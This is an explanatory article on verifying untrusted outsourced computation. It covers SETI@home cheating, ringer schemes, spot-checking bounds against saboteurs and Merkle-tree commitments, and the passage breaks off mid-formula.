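# Ringers, spot-checking and redundancy against cheating in volunteer and outsourced computing

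## Why outsourced computing needs checks

Outsourced computing means sending calculations to machines that belong to someone else. A supervisor splits a large job into tasks, sends each task to a participant, collects the results and decides which to accept and reward. The participant may be an individual with a home computer or a company that sells access to an AI model. The supervisor usually sees only the returned result, and a made-up result can look exactly like a computed one.

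Many of the standard checks against this come from volunteer computing, which Sarmenta (2001), in *Volunteer Computing*, describes as a way for ordinary internet users to share their computers' idle processing power. A volunteer installs a program that fetches tasks from a project's server, runs them and sends back the output. Projects use volunteers because they are cheap. Anderson (2018), in *BOINC*, an account of the software behind most such projects, puts the cost of running a typical project at about $100,000 a year, and estimates that renting the computing power of one of the larger ones from Amazon would cost $42 million a year. The first difference Anderson lists between volunteered and rented machines is that volunteered machines are anonymous and untrusted.

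### Cheating at SETI@home

The best-known case is SETI@home, which researchers at the University of California, Berkeley launched in May 1999 to search radio recordings for signs of extraterrestrial intelligence. Most of the recordings came from the Arecibo telescope in Puerto Rico. Korpela, Anderson and colleagues (2025) explain in *SETI@home* that a program split the recorded frequency band into 256 narrow slices and each slice into 107-second pieces. Each piece, called a "work unit", was one task for a volunteer's computer, which searched it for spikes, pulses and similar patterns and returned a list of what it detected.

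At its peak, SETI@home had about a million active participants. It didn't pay them, but it published leader boards of the volunteers who contributed the most computing. Some people bought powerful new machines just to run SETI@home, and others cheated to raise their ranking.

By December 1999 volunteers were running altered copies of the SETI@home program. Patch-free-Processing's *SETI@home Quotations* (2001), a fan archive of newsgroup posts by the project's staff, includes some irritated posts about this. Matt Lebofsky wrote that the staff could not tell whether a result came from an altered copy, and that the maker of one popular patch had refused to make it identifiable. Many users believed that patch was safe and accurate, but the staff had no way to know whether it was. Eric Korpela complained that most of the programming effort for the next version had gone into making the program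 hard to patch, which delayed the search for pulsed signals until a later release.

*Incentivizing Outsourced Computation* (Belenkiy, Chase and colleagues, 2008) describes two altered clients. One volunteer's "optimized" client returned output that the official program could not reproduce, though nothing else about it looked wrong. Another client did no computing and sent back bogus results.

By then, the staff's server checked for duplicate results and files with altered headers. It also did not count work units that ran for less than a minimum time, which Korpela was surprised to find set at ten minutes. A patient cheat could get past all of these checks because none of them tested whether the reported detections were correct.

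The story reached the newspapers in May 2001, shortly after the project signed up its three millionth user. In *The Search for E.T. Yields Earthly Cheats*, Biersdorfer (2001) reported in the New York Times that fewer than 1% of work units appeared to show tampering. Yet David Anderson, who ran the project and later wrote the BOINC paper, estimated that in some months half of its resources had gone into finding cheats. On the same day, *SETI@home Hacked, Crypto-Jocks to the Rescue* (Britt and Lloyd, 2001) quoted the chief scientist, Dan Werthimer, who called the cheats "a minor nuisance" and said that 99.99% of volunteers were honest and the science had not suffered.

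These accounts conflict less than they seem to. One in ten thousand of three million users is 300 people, and a machine that skips the computing can return far more results than one that does it. The project also had a very small staff. By Korpela's count, four half-time employees ran it from day to day at the end of 1999, and much of his own database work was tracking down hackers and marking their results as invalid. Half of the project's resources may therefore mean the time of one or two people. The 1% figure is more doubtful, because it can include only tampering that somebody noticed.

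Some tampering would have been very hard to notice. If a volunteer's machine reported an alien, Werthimer planned for the staff to check the data themselves, but nobody could do that for the millions of reports that contained nothing of interest. Korpela had written in December 1999 that most of the project's duplicate processing was meant to check that it was not missing candidates, because the most likely error and the most likely fraud would both produce a null result.

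### Four kinds of participant

A wrong result can have several causes, and a check that works well against one of them may do nothing about another.

The most innocent source of wrong results is an honest participant with a faulty machine. Korpela and colleagues name overheating and overclocking (running a processor faster than its rated speed) as causes of error, along with bugs in particular versions of the program. The owner usually does not know anything is wrong, so threats and fines have little effect on the machine's error rate, although they may drive the owner away.

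A lazy or profit-seeking participant wants the reward for as little work as possible. Belenkiy and colleagues model this participant as a "rational" contractor and give the example of a simplified SETI@home task, deciding whether a stretch of radio data contains detectable alien life. The contractor answers "no" every time, saves the electricity and is almost certainly right. This participant doesn't want to harm the supervisor and will do the work properly once honest work is better rewarded than guessing. The reward need not be money. Armin Lenz, a former executive of a commercial distributed-computing company, told Biersdorfer that any incentive invites cheating, "be it stats, money or giveaways".

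Malicious participants, or saboteurs, want the supervisor to accept a wrong answer or waste effort on checking, and they may be willing to lose money to achieve this. Rewarding accuracy does not change their aim, but incentives can still restrict them. In the scheme of Belenkiy and colleagues, a participant must hold enough credit to cover a possible fine, so a saboteur has to do some honest work to keep receiving tasks.

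Colluding participants, who may be lazy or malicious, coordinate their answers. They are dangerous because a supervisor who compares their results will find that they match. One person can do this alone by opening many accounts. SETI@home cancelled the accounts of cheats, but they could sign up again under new names. A popular patch with a bug can produce the same pattern without any conspiracy, because hundreds of well-meaning volunteers return the same wrong number.

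### How often volunteer machines err

For years the designers of checks had to guess how common wrong results were. In *Characterizing Result Errors in Internet Desktop Grids*, Kondo, Araujo and colleagues (2006) gave what they believed were the first quantitative estimates from a real project. They ran an application, XtremLab, on about 4,400 volunteered computers between April and July 2006. It repeated simple arithmetic, recorded every ten seconds how many operations it had completed, and uploaded a file every ten minutes. The researchers counted a file as an error if its format was wrong or it contained values outside the feasible range. They focused on the roughly 600 machines that contributed more than a week of processor time.

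On average, 0.2% of a machine's results were wrong, though the worst machine had an error rate of almost 10%. About 35% of the machines returned at least one bad result during the three months, but the worst tenth of these, about 20 computers, produced 70% of all the errors. The project would have lost less than 5% of its valid output by excluding that tenth, but about 40% by excluding every machine that ever erred and discarding its earlier results.

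Machines also ran for long stretches without errors and then erred in bursts. About half of the machines that erred in one period had not erred in the period before. This is a problem for a supervisor who hopes to test a machine for a while and then trust it.

The harm done by an error rate of 0.2% depends on the computation. SETI@home could lose a few work units in a thousand without much damage. But Kondo and colleagues consider a computation of 10 batches of 100 tasks each, in which one wrong result spoils its whole batch. If errors occur independently at a rate of 0.2%, the chance that a given batch contains at least one is 1 − 0.998¹⁰⁰, or about 18%, and the chance that all ten batches are error-free is only about 13%. To reduce the risk of any error in the whole computation to 1%, the supervisor needs an error rate per result of about 1 in 100,000, which is 200 times lower than the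 measured rate.

The measured rate probably underestimates the total error rate, because wrong but plausible numbers passed both of the researchers' tests. A competent cheat would try to submit such numbers. The researchers also couldn't tell whether an error came from an overheated processor or a hacker, so their figures don't measure how common cheating was. The figures do show that a supervisor would need checks even if every volunteer were honest.

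### Why the supervisor cannot recompute everything

A supervisor able to check every result by redoing the task on a trusted machine would have had no reason to outsource the job. By Anderson's figures, recomputing 1% of a large project's work on rented machines would cost about $420,000 a year, more than four times the cost of running the project.

Some answers take much less work to check than to find, and the difference can vary even between possible answers to the same task. Zandonella (2001), writing in New Scientist, gave the example of a company that is hired to find a secret encryption key and gives each participant's computer thousands of possible keys to try. If a participant reports the key, the supervisor can test it on the message instantly. If the participant reports that none of the keys fits, the only direct way to confirm the report is to try all of them again. SETI@home's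 null results had the same problem.

For other tasks, checking every answer takes a lot of computation. Belenkiy and colleagues give the example of protein folding, where the supervisor would have to refold the protein to check the result. Physical simulations fall in between. Anderson suggests testing whether a simulation conserved energy and whether its final configuration is stable. These tests need little computation and catch many bad results, but a wrong simulation can pass both.

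Where no cheap test of the answer exists, supervisors have relied mainly on three devices.

- A ringer is an input whose result the supervisor has computed in advance and planted in a participant's share of a search. A participant who returns the share without reporting the planted result has probably not searched all of it.
- A spot-check is a test of a randomly chosen part of a participant's results. The supervisor either recomputes that part or uses a known-answer task, meaning one whose correct answer it already holds.
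- Replication means giving the same task to several participants and comparing their answers. The supervisor accepts a result once enough of the answers match, and the required number of matches is the quorum.

SETI@home chose replication partly because it had enough members to send every piece of data to several of them. It had 2.7 million in April 2001. Anderson, who was by then also chief technical officer of a commercial distributed-computing company, told Zandonella that ringers could be useful to firms that couldn't replicate work this way.

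### Work done and answer correct

Philippe Golle and Ilya Mironov, two doctoral students at Stanford, had just presented their ringer scheme in *Uncheatable Distributed Computations* (2001). When Biersdorfer asked about the scheme, Anderson said it was a way to verify that a participant's computer had done all the work it was supposed to do, but "it still doesn't guarantee that the answer they give you back is correct."

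Anderson's remark distinguishes two easily confused goals. A supervisor may want evidence that the participant did the work or evidence that the answer is right, and can have either one without the other.

Someone can return a correct answer without computing it. Anderson later gave the example of testing whether numbers are prime. Most of these tests give the same result, so a cheat who always returns that result will usually be correct and get credit. Comparing answers does not help much, because the guess usually matches the honest result. Anderson proposes making the program also return output that depends on the intermediate steps, which a guesser does not have.

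A participant can also do all the work and still return a wrong result. For example, an overheated processor can make an error, or a saboteur can alter the result after computing it. Test cases with known answers give only partial protection. In February 2000 a contributor to a mailing list for users of the NetBSD operating system wondered why SETI@home did not slip in a few such cases and discard the answers of anyone who failed them. Seebach (2000), in *Re: seti clients going away*, replied that a client might well answer any given collection of test cases correctly and still introduce errors on other inputs. This objection is strongest for rare faults that depend on the input, but a client that does no computing would fail at the first test case whose answer it could not guess.

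Whether proof of work is also good evidence of a correct answer depends on the job. In a search for an encryption key, it usually is, because a sound machine that tries every key in its share will find the right one if it is there. The exception is a participant who finds the key and doesn't report it. In a long simulation, one arithmetic error can spoil everything after it, so proof that the machine ran for the full week is weak evidence that the number it returned is correct.

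## Planting precomputed answers in a search

Golle and Mironov designed their 2001 schemes for searches in which almost every honest participant has nothing to report, such as the search for an encryption key.

### The parts of the model

Suppose a supervisor has a message and its encrypted form and wants to find the key that turns one into the other. The cipher is DES, an old standard with 2⁵⁶ possible keys. The supervisor splits the keys into about 67 million shares of 2³⁰ (roughly a billion) keys each and gives one share to each participant.

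In Golle and Mironov's model, the function f takes a key and returns the message encrypted under that key. The participant evaluates f on every key in its share. A screener, a small program that runs alongside, checks each key and its output to determine whether to report the key. In a plain search, it reports a key only if the output equals the given ciphertext. A public payment rule sets the participant's fee based on its report.

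The function must be one-way, meaning it is quick to compute forwards but nobody has a feasible way to run it backwards. In practice, a participant who sees an output and wants the key behind it has to try keys until one fits.

The paper offers a weaker and a stronger guarantee. The weaker one, called the financial property, is that a participant cannot raise its expected profit by skipping work and claiming to have done it. The stronger one specifies a coverage constant, the expected fraction of the assigned work that a profit-maximising participant does before asking for payment. If the real key is equally likely to be anywhere in the search space, a coverage constant of 0.9 leaves a 10% chance that the participant assigned the portion containing it stops before reaching it.

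### Magic numbers: payment by milestone

The weaker scheme needs no planted answers. The supervisor declares a class of outputs "magic", such as those that begin with 20 zero bits, and pays a small fixed amount for each key that produces one. About one key in 2²⁰ does so by chance, so a full share of 2³⁰ keys should contain about 1,024 of these milestones. Because f is one-way, the only way to find them is to try keys, and a participant who does half the work can expect half the money. The supervisor checks each claimed milestone with a single evaluation of f, so checking a full share takes about a millionth of the participant's work.

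The participant does not have to trust the supervisor to prepare anything honestly, because the rule for what counts as magic is public, there are no secret answers, and both sides can count the milestones.

The idea had come up some years earlier. In August 1997 Steve Reid suggested on a cryptography mailing list that participants in key-breaking contests should report "near misses" along with each block of keys they had searched, and that the server should ignore anyone who sent bogus ones. Shostack (1997), in *Checking for cheaters in distributed challenges*, replied that ignoring suspects would show cheats what the server was checking for. He preferred to keep sending suspects work and use them to check one another, since the server would not be relying on their results anyway.

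Bitcoin mining pools now pay in much the same way. Miners search for an input whose hash, a scrambled output of fixed length, meets a very strict condition. *APoW* (Lerner, 2026) describes how pool members show that they are working by submitting partial solutions, which meet an easier condition. The pool divides its income according to these contributions.

Milestones measure work only approximately. The count for a full share varies by chance, with a standard deviation of about 32 around the mean of 1,024. A participant that stopped after 95% of its share would expect about 973 milestones, and an honest one has roughly a 5% chance of finding that few or fewer. The supervisor therefore pays a fair price for the work but can't tell whether the last few percent of the keys went untried, and the key being sought could be among them.

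### Basic ringers and the last-ringer problem

Ringers give the supervisor a direct test of whether the participant searched the share. For each share, the basic scheme works as follows.

1. The supervisor picks n keys at random from the share and computes f for each. These keys are the ringers.
2. It mixes the n outputs with the encrypted message it actually wants to break, and sends the participant this list of n + 1 values.
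3. The participant evaluates f on every key. Whenever an output is on the list, the screener reports the key.
4. The supervisor pays the full fee if the report contains all n ringers, and nothing otherwise. The participant gets only one attempt.

The single attempt is essential, because a participant with several could submit its report after each new find and see whether it had finished.

With ten ringers, a participant that searches only half its share has a 1 in 1,024 chance of finding them all, so skipping that much work is unlikely to go undetected. But the participant knows how many ringers there are. Once it has found all ten, it stops searching, because its fee is secure and more work would not increase it.

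The n random ringers divide the share into n + 1 gaps, each averaging 1/(n + 1) of the share. The participant skips the gap after the last ringer, so on average it covers n/(n + 1) of the work. Golle and Mironov give a slightly lower coverage constant, 1 − 1/n. For ten ringers the two figures are 0.909 and 0.900, and the difference shrinks as n grows.

Either way, about a tenth of the keys go untried. Adding ringers reduces the loss only slowly. Reaching a coverage constant of 0.99985 would take about 6,500 ringers per share. To make ringers for all 67 million shares, the supervisor would have to compute about as many outputs as a full search of 400 shares requires, and each participant would have to compare its results with a list of thousands of values.

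### Bogus ringers: hiding how many there are

A better remedy is to hide the stopping point. The supervisor plants 2n values in every share's list, but only some are true ringers, meaning that a key in the share produces them. The rest are bogus ringers, which no key in the share produces. The supervisor can make a bogus ringer by encrypting the message under a key from outside the share, so it looks like any other output.

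For each share, the supervisor secretly draws the number of true ringers, from n + 1 to 2n. The probability is about 1/2 for n + 1, about 1/4 for n + 2, and so on, halving with each further ringer. The participant is paid only if it returns every true ringer. Zandonella emphasised this uncertainty in New Scientist, writing that cheats must try all their keys because they don't know how many fakes there are.

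Suppose n = 10 and a participant has found 12 ringers after searching 80% of its share. Given how the supervisor draws the number of true ringers, there is only about a 25% chance that the other eight values on the list are all bogus and the participant can safely stop. Stopping would save a fifth of the work at about a 75% risk of losing the whole fee.

The paper's second theorem gives a coverage constant of 1 − 1/(n·2ⁿ⁺¹) − (4/n)ⁿ. The two subtracted terms correspond to the two situations in which stopping early can make sense for a participant. The bound can be derived by considering what the participant may have found.

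*Up to n ringers.* There are always at least n + 1, so a participant that stops here is certain to lose the fee.

A participant who finds all 2n ringers knows none are left and can safely stop. This can happen only when every planted value is true, which has a probability of about 1/2ⁿ. By the argument about gaps, the participant then skips roughly 1/(2n) of the share. Multiplying the two gives the first subtracted term, 1/(n·2ⁿ⁺¹).

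*Some number in between.* Suppose the fee only just covers the cost of searching the whole share, and measure both in units of the fee. A participant that has searched a fraction x can finish, which costs another 1 − x and brings in 1, for a net value of x. Or it can stop and collect 1 with probability p, the chance that no true ringer remains. Stopping is therefore the better choice only if p is greater than x. (A higher fee makes finishing even more attractive.)

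Stopping early is most tempting when a participant has found 2n − 1 ringers and only one value on the list is unaccounted for. Before the search, a total of 2n − 1 ringers was twice as likely as a total of 2n. If the participant has completed a fraction x of the search without finding another ringer, p is 1/(1 + n(1 − x)), which is greater than x only when x is less than 1/n. When the participant has found fewer ringers, the same comparison also favours finishing once x reaches 1/n, provided n is at least 5.

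So the only remaining danger is a participant that finds more than n ringers within the first 1/n of its share. The chance that any particular n ringers all lie in that part is (1/n)ⁿ. There are at most 4ⁿ ways to choose n ringers out of 2n, so the probability of finding that many so early is at most (4/n)ⁿ. The bound pessimistically assumes that such a participant did no work at all, which gives the second subtracted term.

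For n = 10, the first term is about 0.00005 and the second about 0.00010, which leaves a coverage constant of about 0.99985. The supervisor computes 20 values per share, while basic ringers would require about 6,500 for the same result. Over the whole search, the supervisor's 20 values per share add up to about as many evaluations as one and a quarter shares.

The bound is useless when n is 4 or less, because the last term is then at least 1 and the guaranteed coverage is less than zero. The table compares the bound with a basic scheme that uses the same number of planted values, all of them true.

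| n | Values planted (2n) | Basic ringers: expected coverage, 2n/(2n + 1) | Bogus ringers: guaranteed coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 8 | 0.889 | none |
| 5 | 10 | 0.909 | 0.669 |
| 6 | 12 | 0.923 | 0.911 |
| 7 | 14 | 0.933 | 0.980 |
| 8 | 16 | 0.941 | 0.996 |
| 10 | 20 | 0.952 | 0.99985 |

The low figures in the last column come from crude counting and do not mean that a scheme with five bogus ringers works worse than the basic one. The factor 4ⁿ is a large overestimate. With n = 10, a more exact count of the combinations puts the chance of finding 11 ringers in the first tenth of a share below 2 in a million, so the second term could be about sixty times smaller. A supervisor who wants a proven guarantee should still use at least seven or eight, and has little reason to use fewer, since each additional ringer takes only one more evaluation of f.

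### Magic ringers: hiding which finds count

A participant in the bogus-ringer scheme can still recognise and count the ringers it finds. The fourth scheme prevents this by combining ringers with magic numbers. The participant must report every key whose output falls in a magic class. The supervisor's ringers meet this condition, but so do many ordinary keys, and the participant can't tell which are which. The supervisor checks that its ringers are in the report.

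If the participant learned nothing from its finds, stopping after a fraction x of its share would succeed with probability xⁿ, where n is the number of ringers. With ten ringers and 95% of the work done, that is about 60%, a bad gamble to avoid 5% of the work. But the participant learns a little, because an unusually large number of matches early in the search suggests that the ringers are already among them. The more ordinary matches there are to hide the ringers, the less often chance produces such a misleading excess.

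The coverage constant for this scheme is 1 − n³·0.9^(M(n−3)), where n is the number of ringers and M sets how many ordinary matches surround them. The constant is very sensitive to M. With n = 10, doubling M from 10 to 20 raises the guaranteed coverage from about 0.37 to about 0.9996. Ten ringers provide no guarantee when M is below 10, and three or fewer provide none for any M.

Magic ringers are not necessarily the best choice for every search. At n = 10 and M = 20, they guarantee slightly less coverage than bogus ringers with the same n, and participants have to send back more matches. The advantage is that participants cannot tell how many of the ringers they have found.

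### Where a supervisor can plant ringers

All the ringer schemes depend on f being one-way. If a participant could invert f, it could compute the ringers directly from the values on its list and return them without searching.

The function also needs a large range of possible outputs. A DES output has 64 bits, so the chance that some other key in a share of 2³⁰ keys produces a given listed value is about 1 in 17 billion. With 32-bit outputs, about 22% of shares would report a false key. A function that answers only "yes" or "no", like the simplified SETI@home task, cannot support ringers of this kind, because nearly every input matches a listed "no".

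Third, the work must be parallel, meaning that a participant can evaluate each input independently of the others. The supervisor can then compute f at a few random points without doing the rest. In a long simulation, each step starts from the result of the one before, so the supervisor would have to compute the first million steps to learn the result of step one million. Supervisors have to check sequential work by other means, such as giving parts of it to several participants.

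Even a key search can fail to meet these conditions. In *Hardening Functions for Large-Scale Distributed Computations*, Szajda, Lawson and Owen compare two versions of the DES search. In the first, the supervisor knows the original message, as in the example above, and can make a ringer by encrypting that message under any key. In the second, the supervisor has only the encrypted text and asks participants for any key that decrypts it into plausible text. A ringer must then be a wrong key that happens to produce plausible text. Such keys are hard to find, and Szajda and colleagues warn that searching for them may take more work than giving every task to two participants. They also adapt ringers to optimisation problems and random simulations, where it is again difficult to find planted results that look genuine.

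The payment rule can penalize honest participants with faulty machines. If a machine gets one evaluation in a thousand wrong and its share contains 12 true ringers, it has about a 1.2% chance of missing at least one, in which case the participant loses the entire fee. Ringers are also a weak way to detect errors at this rate, because the machine will pass the test almost 99% of the time. They work well against participants who skip a large part of the search, which is what Golle and Mironov designed them for.

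### Ringers that release the payment

A participant in a ringer scheme also has to trust the supervisor. A dishonest supervisor could include a value that no key produces, count it as a true ringer and refuse to pay the participant for not finding it. Carbunar and Tripunitara (2008), in *Conditional payments for computing markets*, present what they believe is the first scheme that both checks the work and ensures the worker is paid for it. They developed the idea further in *Payments for Outsourced Computations* (2012).

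One solution is to make payment depend on finding the ringers. A bank issues a payment token, and the supervisor encrypts it with a key derived from the true ringers. A participant who finds all of them can reconstruct the key and cash the token without the supervisor's help. The bank takes no part in the computation and does not need to know what it is about.

In the first of three designs, the supervisor mixes true and bogus ringers as before, and the participant may ask it to open a few at random before starting work. The supervisor can still cheat by corrupting a single ringer, which is enough to make the token worthless. With 200 ringers and ten challenges, the participant has only a 5% chance of noticing. The second design splits the token into more pieces than the participant needs, so a supervisor must corrupt many pieces to cheat. With 30 spare pieces and 30 challenges, the participant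 catches this more than 99% of the time. But the participant can now rebuild the token without finding every ringer, so it can stop early, which the bogus ringers were meant to prevent.

The third design removes this redundancy. The supervisor prepares r sets of ringers, each locking one piece of the token, and the participant needs every piece. Before starting, the participant picks r − 1 sets for the supervisor to open, which reveals their pieces and lets the participant check that the sets are valid. The participant then searches for the ringers in the remaining set. To cheat, the supervisor must corrupt only the set that the participant leaves closed, so it succeeds with a probability of 1/r, or 1% with 100 sets. Only the bank can recognise the last piece. Otherwise, the participant could test the piece after finding each ringer and would know when to stop searching.

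The overhead is small. In tests on ordinary desktop machines, Carbunar and Tripunitara found that the supervisor could compute 100 sets of ten ringers in less than 0.3 seconds for a search that inverts a hash function, and in less than 1.2 seconds for a number-theory search with a slower function. A single machine acting as the bank could issue and redeem about 100 tokens a second. The supervisor computes 1,000 ringers to use ten, but for a share of a billion inputs this adds about one evaluation per million inputs.

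An honest participant can lose its payment by chance. If an input in its share happens to produce one of the bogus values, the participant will include it and derive the wrong key. This is very unlikely with long outputs, but with the 32-bit outputs of the earlier example and ten bogus ringers, it would happen about 92% of the time.

### Hits that nobody reports

A participant that returns every ringer has very probably searched nearly all of its share, but it can still leave the real key out of its report. The supervisor doesn't know whether the share contained the key, so it can't distinguish this report from that of an honest participant whose share didn't contain it.

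To keep the real find and return only the ringers, a participant has to know which is which. This is often easy. The encrypted message may be public, and two participants who compare their lists will see that the ringers differ while the value the supervisor wants appears on both. Carbunar and Tripunitara avoid the problem by assuming that participants are "lazy but honest" and will return any real hits. This assumption is reasonable when a hit is worthless to the person who finds it, but much less so when the hit is an encryption key that someone else would pay for. *Searching for High-Value Rare Events with Uncheatable Grid Computing* (Du and Goodrich, 2005) calls participants who keep such finds "hoarding" clients and treats them as a separate threat from lazy ones.

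Mining pools have the same problem, with money at stake. A miner can submit all its partial solutions, collect its part of the pool's income and throw away any full solution it finds. *The Miner’s Dilemma* (2014) points out that this lowers the attacker's own revenue from the pool along with everyone else's, but also analyses a version in which one pool secretly joins another as an ordinary member and passes the work to its own miners. Full solutions are so rare that even an honest miner may go a long time without finding one. Lerner writes that "unsuccessful search effort leaves no auditable trace".

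One proposed defence, "oblivious shares", which Lerner attributes to Rosenfeld, stops miners from recognising full solutions. The pool keeps back a secret needed to tell them from partial ones. A miner then can't pick out the full solutions to discard, and must submit everything that might count in order to get paid. Bitcoin would have to change its basic rules to allow this, and every user would have to update their software. The pool's operator would also be the only one able to recognise a valid solution, so miners would have to trust it to announce the ones they find.

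## Choosing how many results to spot-check

Ringers suit searches that use a one-way function, but a supervisor can spot-check any task it can repeat or whose answer it already knows. It has to decide how many results to check. Sarmenta calculated the effect of a given amount of checking in a volunteer project attacked by saboteurs.

### Backtracking and blacklisting

In Sarmenta's model, the supervisor hands out a batch of independent tasks to participants who all work at about the same speed. A fraction f of the participants are saboteurs. Each saboteur returns a wrong result with probability s, the sabotage rate, independently for each task. Each task a participant receives is a spot-check with probability q, and the participant cannot tell spot-checks from real tasks.

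When a participant fails a check, the supervisor discards everything the participant has returned in the current batch and gives those tasks to others (backtracking). The supervisor also bans the participant from further work (blacklisting). With backtracking, a low checking rate can be enough, because one failed check also removes the participant's other bad results from the batch, including unchecked ones. In this model, backtracking stops at the start of the current batch, since the supervisor may already have used earlier results to prepare the new tasks.

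At q = 0.1, the supervisor hands out 1/(1 − q), or about 1.11, tasks for every real one. The job may take somewhat more than 1.11 times as long as it would without spot-checks, because the remaining participants must take over the work of those who were banned.

### Why moderate sabotage does the most damage

If there are no checks, a saboteur does the most harm by returning nothing but wrong results. Under spot-checks, this gets it banned almost at once. Its chance of failing a check on any one task is qs, so it survives a batch of n tasks with probability (1 − qs)ⁿ. Only saboteurs who survive can leave errors in the final results, and the expected error rate is

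sf(1 − qs)ⁿ / [(1 − f) + f(1 − qs)ⁿ].

The denominator is the share of the original participants who are still there at the end. For f = 0.1, q = 0.1 and n = 50, the formula gives these figures:

| Sabotage rate s | Expected bad results in 50 tasks | Chance of surviving the batch | Final error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 1 | 90% | 0.18% |
| 0.05 | 2.5 | 78% | 0.40% |
| 0.2 | 10 | 36% | 0.78% |
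| 0.5 | 25 | 8% | 0.42% |
| 1 | 50 | 0.5% | 0.06% |

Saboteurs who submit bad results more often can do more harm, but they are less likely to escape spot-checks. Those who cheat at an intermediate rate therefore do the most harm on average, and there is a simple upper limit on that harm.

If a saboteur plans to return b = ns bad results over the batch, its chance of surviving is at most e^(−qb), where e is about 2.718. The supervisor therefore accepts at most b·e^(−qb) bad results on average. This bound is largest at b = 1/q, where it equals 1/(qe). At q = 0.1, the saboteur's best plan is to return about ten bad results. All ten get through roughly 37% of the time and none do otherwise, for an average of 3.7.

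The saboteurs are a fraction f of the participants, so they leave at most f/(qe) bad results per original participant. The honest fraction, 1 − f, returns n results each. Dividing the first quantity by the second gives Sarmenta's bound:

error rate < (1/(qne)) · (f/(1 − f)).

With f = 0.1, q = 0.1 and n = 50, the bound is about 0.8%. Without checks, the same saboteurs could make 10% of the results wrong, so spot-checking cuts the worst-case error rate by a factor of about twelve and adds 11% to the work.

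The limit of 1/(qe) bad results per saboteur does not depend on the length of the batch, so they make up a smaller share of a longer batch. Doubling n to 100 halves the bound to 0.4%. Doubling the checking rate to 0.2 has the same effect but raises the extra work from 11% to 25%. The bound assumes a saboteur who knows q and n and chooses s accordingly. If s is fixed instead, the error rate falls exponentially as n grows.

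Replication at least doubles the work. In *Studying Sabotage-Tolerance Mechanisms through Web-based Parallel Parametric Analysis and Monte Carlo Simulation*, Sarmenta concludes that spot-checking performs better than replication when the supervisor can accept an error rate of around 1%, especially if more than about 5% of participants are saboteurs.

The longer the batch, the more likely an honest participant with an imperfect machine is to fail a check. The volunteered computers that Kondo and colleagues measured got 0.2% of their results wrong on average. At q = 0.1, a machine with that error rate has a 1% chance of failing a check within 50 tasks, but a 63% chance within 5,000. Sarmenta did not want to permanently ban a good machine because of a power fluctuation or an operating-system glitch. The supervisor could discard the machine's results and let it back in, but would then have to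 let saboteurs back in as well.

### Coming back under a new name

Saboteurs may return even if the supervisor bans them. Sarmenta points out that anyone can open a new email account within minutes. Blocking internet addresses does not work either, because many providers assign customers a new one each time they connect. A project could ask for a home address and telephone number, but this would probably turn away many honest volunteers too.

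One kind of saboteur stays until it fails a check, then immediately rejoins under another name. It loses the results it has returned so far but can start again with the rest of the batch. This raises the bound to f/(qn), which is 2% in the example, or about two and a half times the bound with an effective ban.

A smarter saboteur can change its name after every l tasks to try to leave before it fails a spot-check. The supervisor then has no reason to discard the results submitted under the old name, and the bound becomes approximately f/(ql). For l = 10 this is 0.1/(0.1 × 10), or 10%, which is no better than not checking.

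The bound is loose for such short stays. Sarmenta derives it from a more exact formula, which gives 5.9% in this case if saboteurs return only wrong results. With the checks, the supervisor does 11% more work but cuts the error rate by less than half. Spot-checking is practically useless against a saboteur who submits one bad result under each name.

A participant can expect to face ql checks under one name. The bound improves on no checking only if ql is greater than one. Longer batches no longer help, because the saboteur will be gone before the batch ends.

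A supervisor who relies on bans therefore has to make new identities hard to obtain. Staab (2010), in *Reliable Information Acquisition in the Presence of Malicious Sources*, discusses this defence against the "Sybil attack", in which one attacker runs many fake identities, and warns that the usual obstacles are weak. A test that only a human can pass takes a few seconds to solve, so one person could still create thousands of identities in a few hours. Requiring a special device for each identity would cost attackers more, but it would cost honest participants just as much.

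The supervisor could also refuse to use any results until the participant has completed a minimum number of tasks under the same name. At f = 0.1 and q = 0.1, a minimum of 100 tasks lowers the bound f/(ql) to 1%. But the supervisor then loses the work of honest volunteers who quit before reaching the minimum, which may be a serious loss in a project with high turnover.

Sarmenta also suggests making new participants wait for the next batch, so that a saboteur gains nothing by leaving early and the original bound applies again. This is reasonable for short batches but leaves willing volunteers idle during long ones. Sarmenta's other suggestion is to keep sending tasks to a saboteur who has failed a check and quietly ignore the answers, so that the saboteur doesn't know it needs a new name. Shostack had recommended much the same in 1997 for key-breaking contests.

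### Checking after the participant has committed

Sarmenta's checks apply to whole tasks, but a single task may consist of millions of small computations, and the participant may return only a few of the results. Murugesan and Du, in *Uncheatable Grid Computing and Its Application in Drug Discovery*, describe a customer who pays $200 for the scoring of 100 million ways of fitting two molecules together and receives a list of the best 100. The customer can recompute those 100 scores, but this does not show whether the participant calculated the rest.

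If the supervisor announces in advance which of the other scores it will randomly test, the participant can compute just those. Having the participant send every score avoids this but requires sending a very large amount of data. Du, Jia and colleagues (2004), in *Uncheatable grid computing*, solve this by having the participant first send one short value that commits it to all its results. The supervisor names the samples only after receiving that value.

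The commitment is the top of a Merkle tree, which is built with a hash function. A hash function turns any input into a short fingerprint, and no one knows a practical way to find two inputs with the same fingerprint. Suppose the participant has eight results: 3, 8, 18, 7, 1, 25, 16 and 4.

1. The participant hashes the results in pairs. C is the hash of 3 and 8, D of 18 and 7, E of 1 and 25, and F of 16 and 4.
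2. It hashes these values in pairs. A is the hash of C and D, and B is the hash of E and F.
3. It hashes A and B together to get the root, R, and sends only R to the supervisor.
4. The supervisor now asks for a randomly chosen result, say the second.
5. The participant sends the result, 8, along with 3, D and B.
6. The supervisor recomputes the second result itself and confirms that it is 8. It then hashes 3 and 8 to get C, hashes C and D to get A, and hashes A and B. If the outcome is R, then 8 was in the tree from the start.

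A participant who skipped the second computation and made up the result 5 cannot pass the check in step 5. If it sends 5, the supervisor's own calculation will show that the result is wrong. If it now does the computation and sends 8, the hashes will not produce R.

With eight results, each proof contains three values besides the result itself. Each doubling of the number of results adds one more value, so with a billion results a proof needs about 30. For a docking job with 10 billion scores, of which the supervisor recomputes 1,000, Murugesan and Du estimate that sending everything would take 20 gigabytes and the commitment scheme would take 0.53 megabytes. They also adapted the scheme to a docking program that builds partly on its own earlier steps, so the small computations do not have to be fully independent.

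### How many samples are enough

Suppose the participant honestly computes a share r of the results and guesses the others, and that each guess is right with probability g. A random sample falls on an honest result with probability r. Otherwise, with probability 1 − r, it falls on a guess, which passes if it happens to be right. The participant therefore survives m independent samples with probability

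(r + (1 − r)g)ᵐ.

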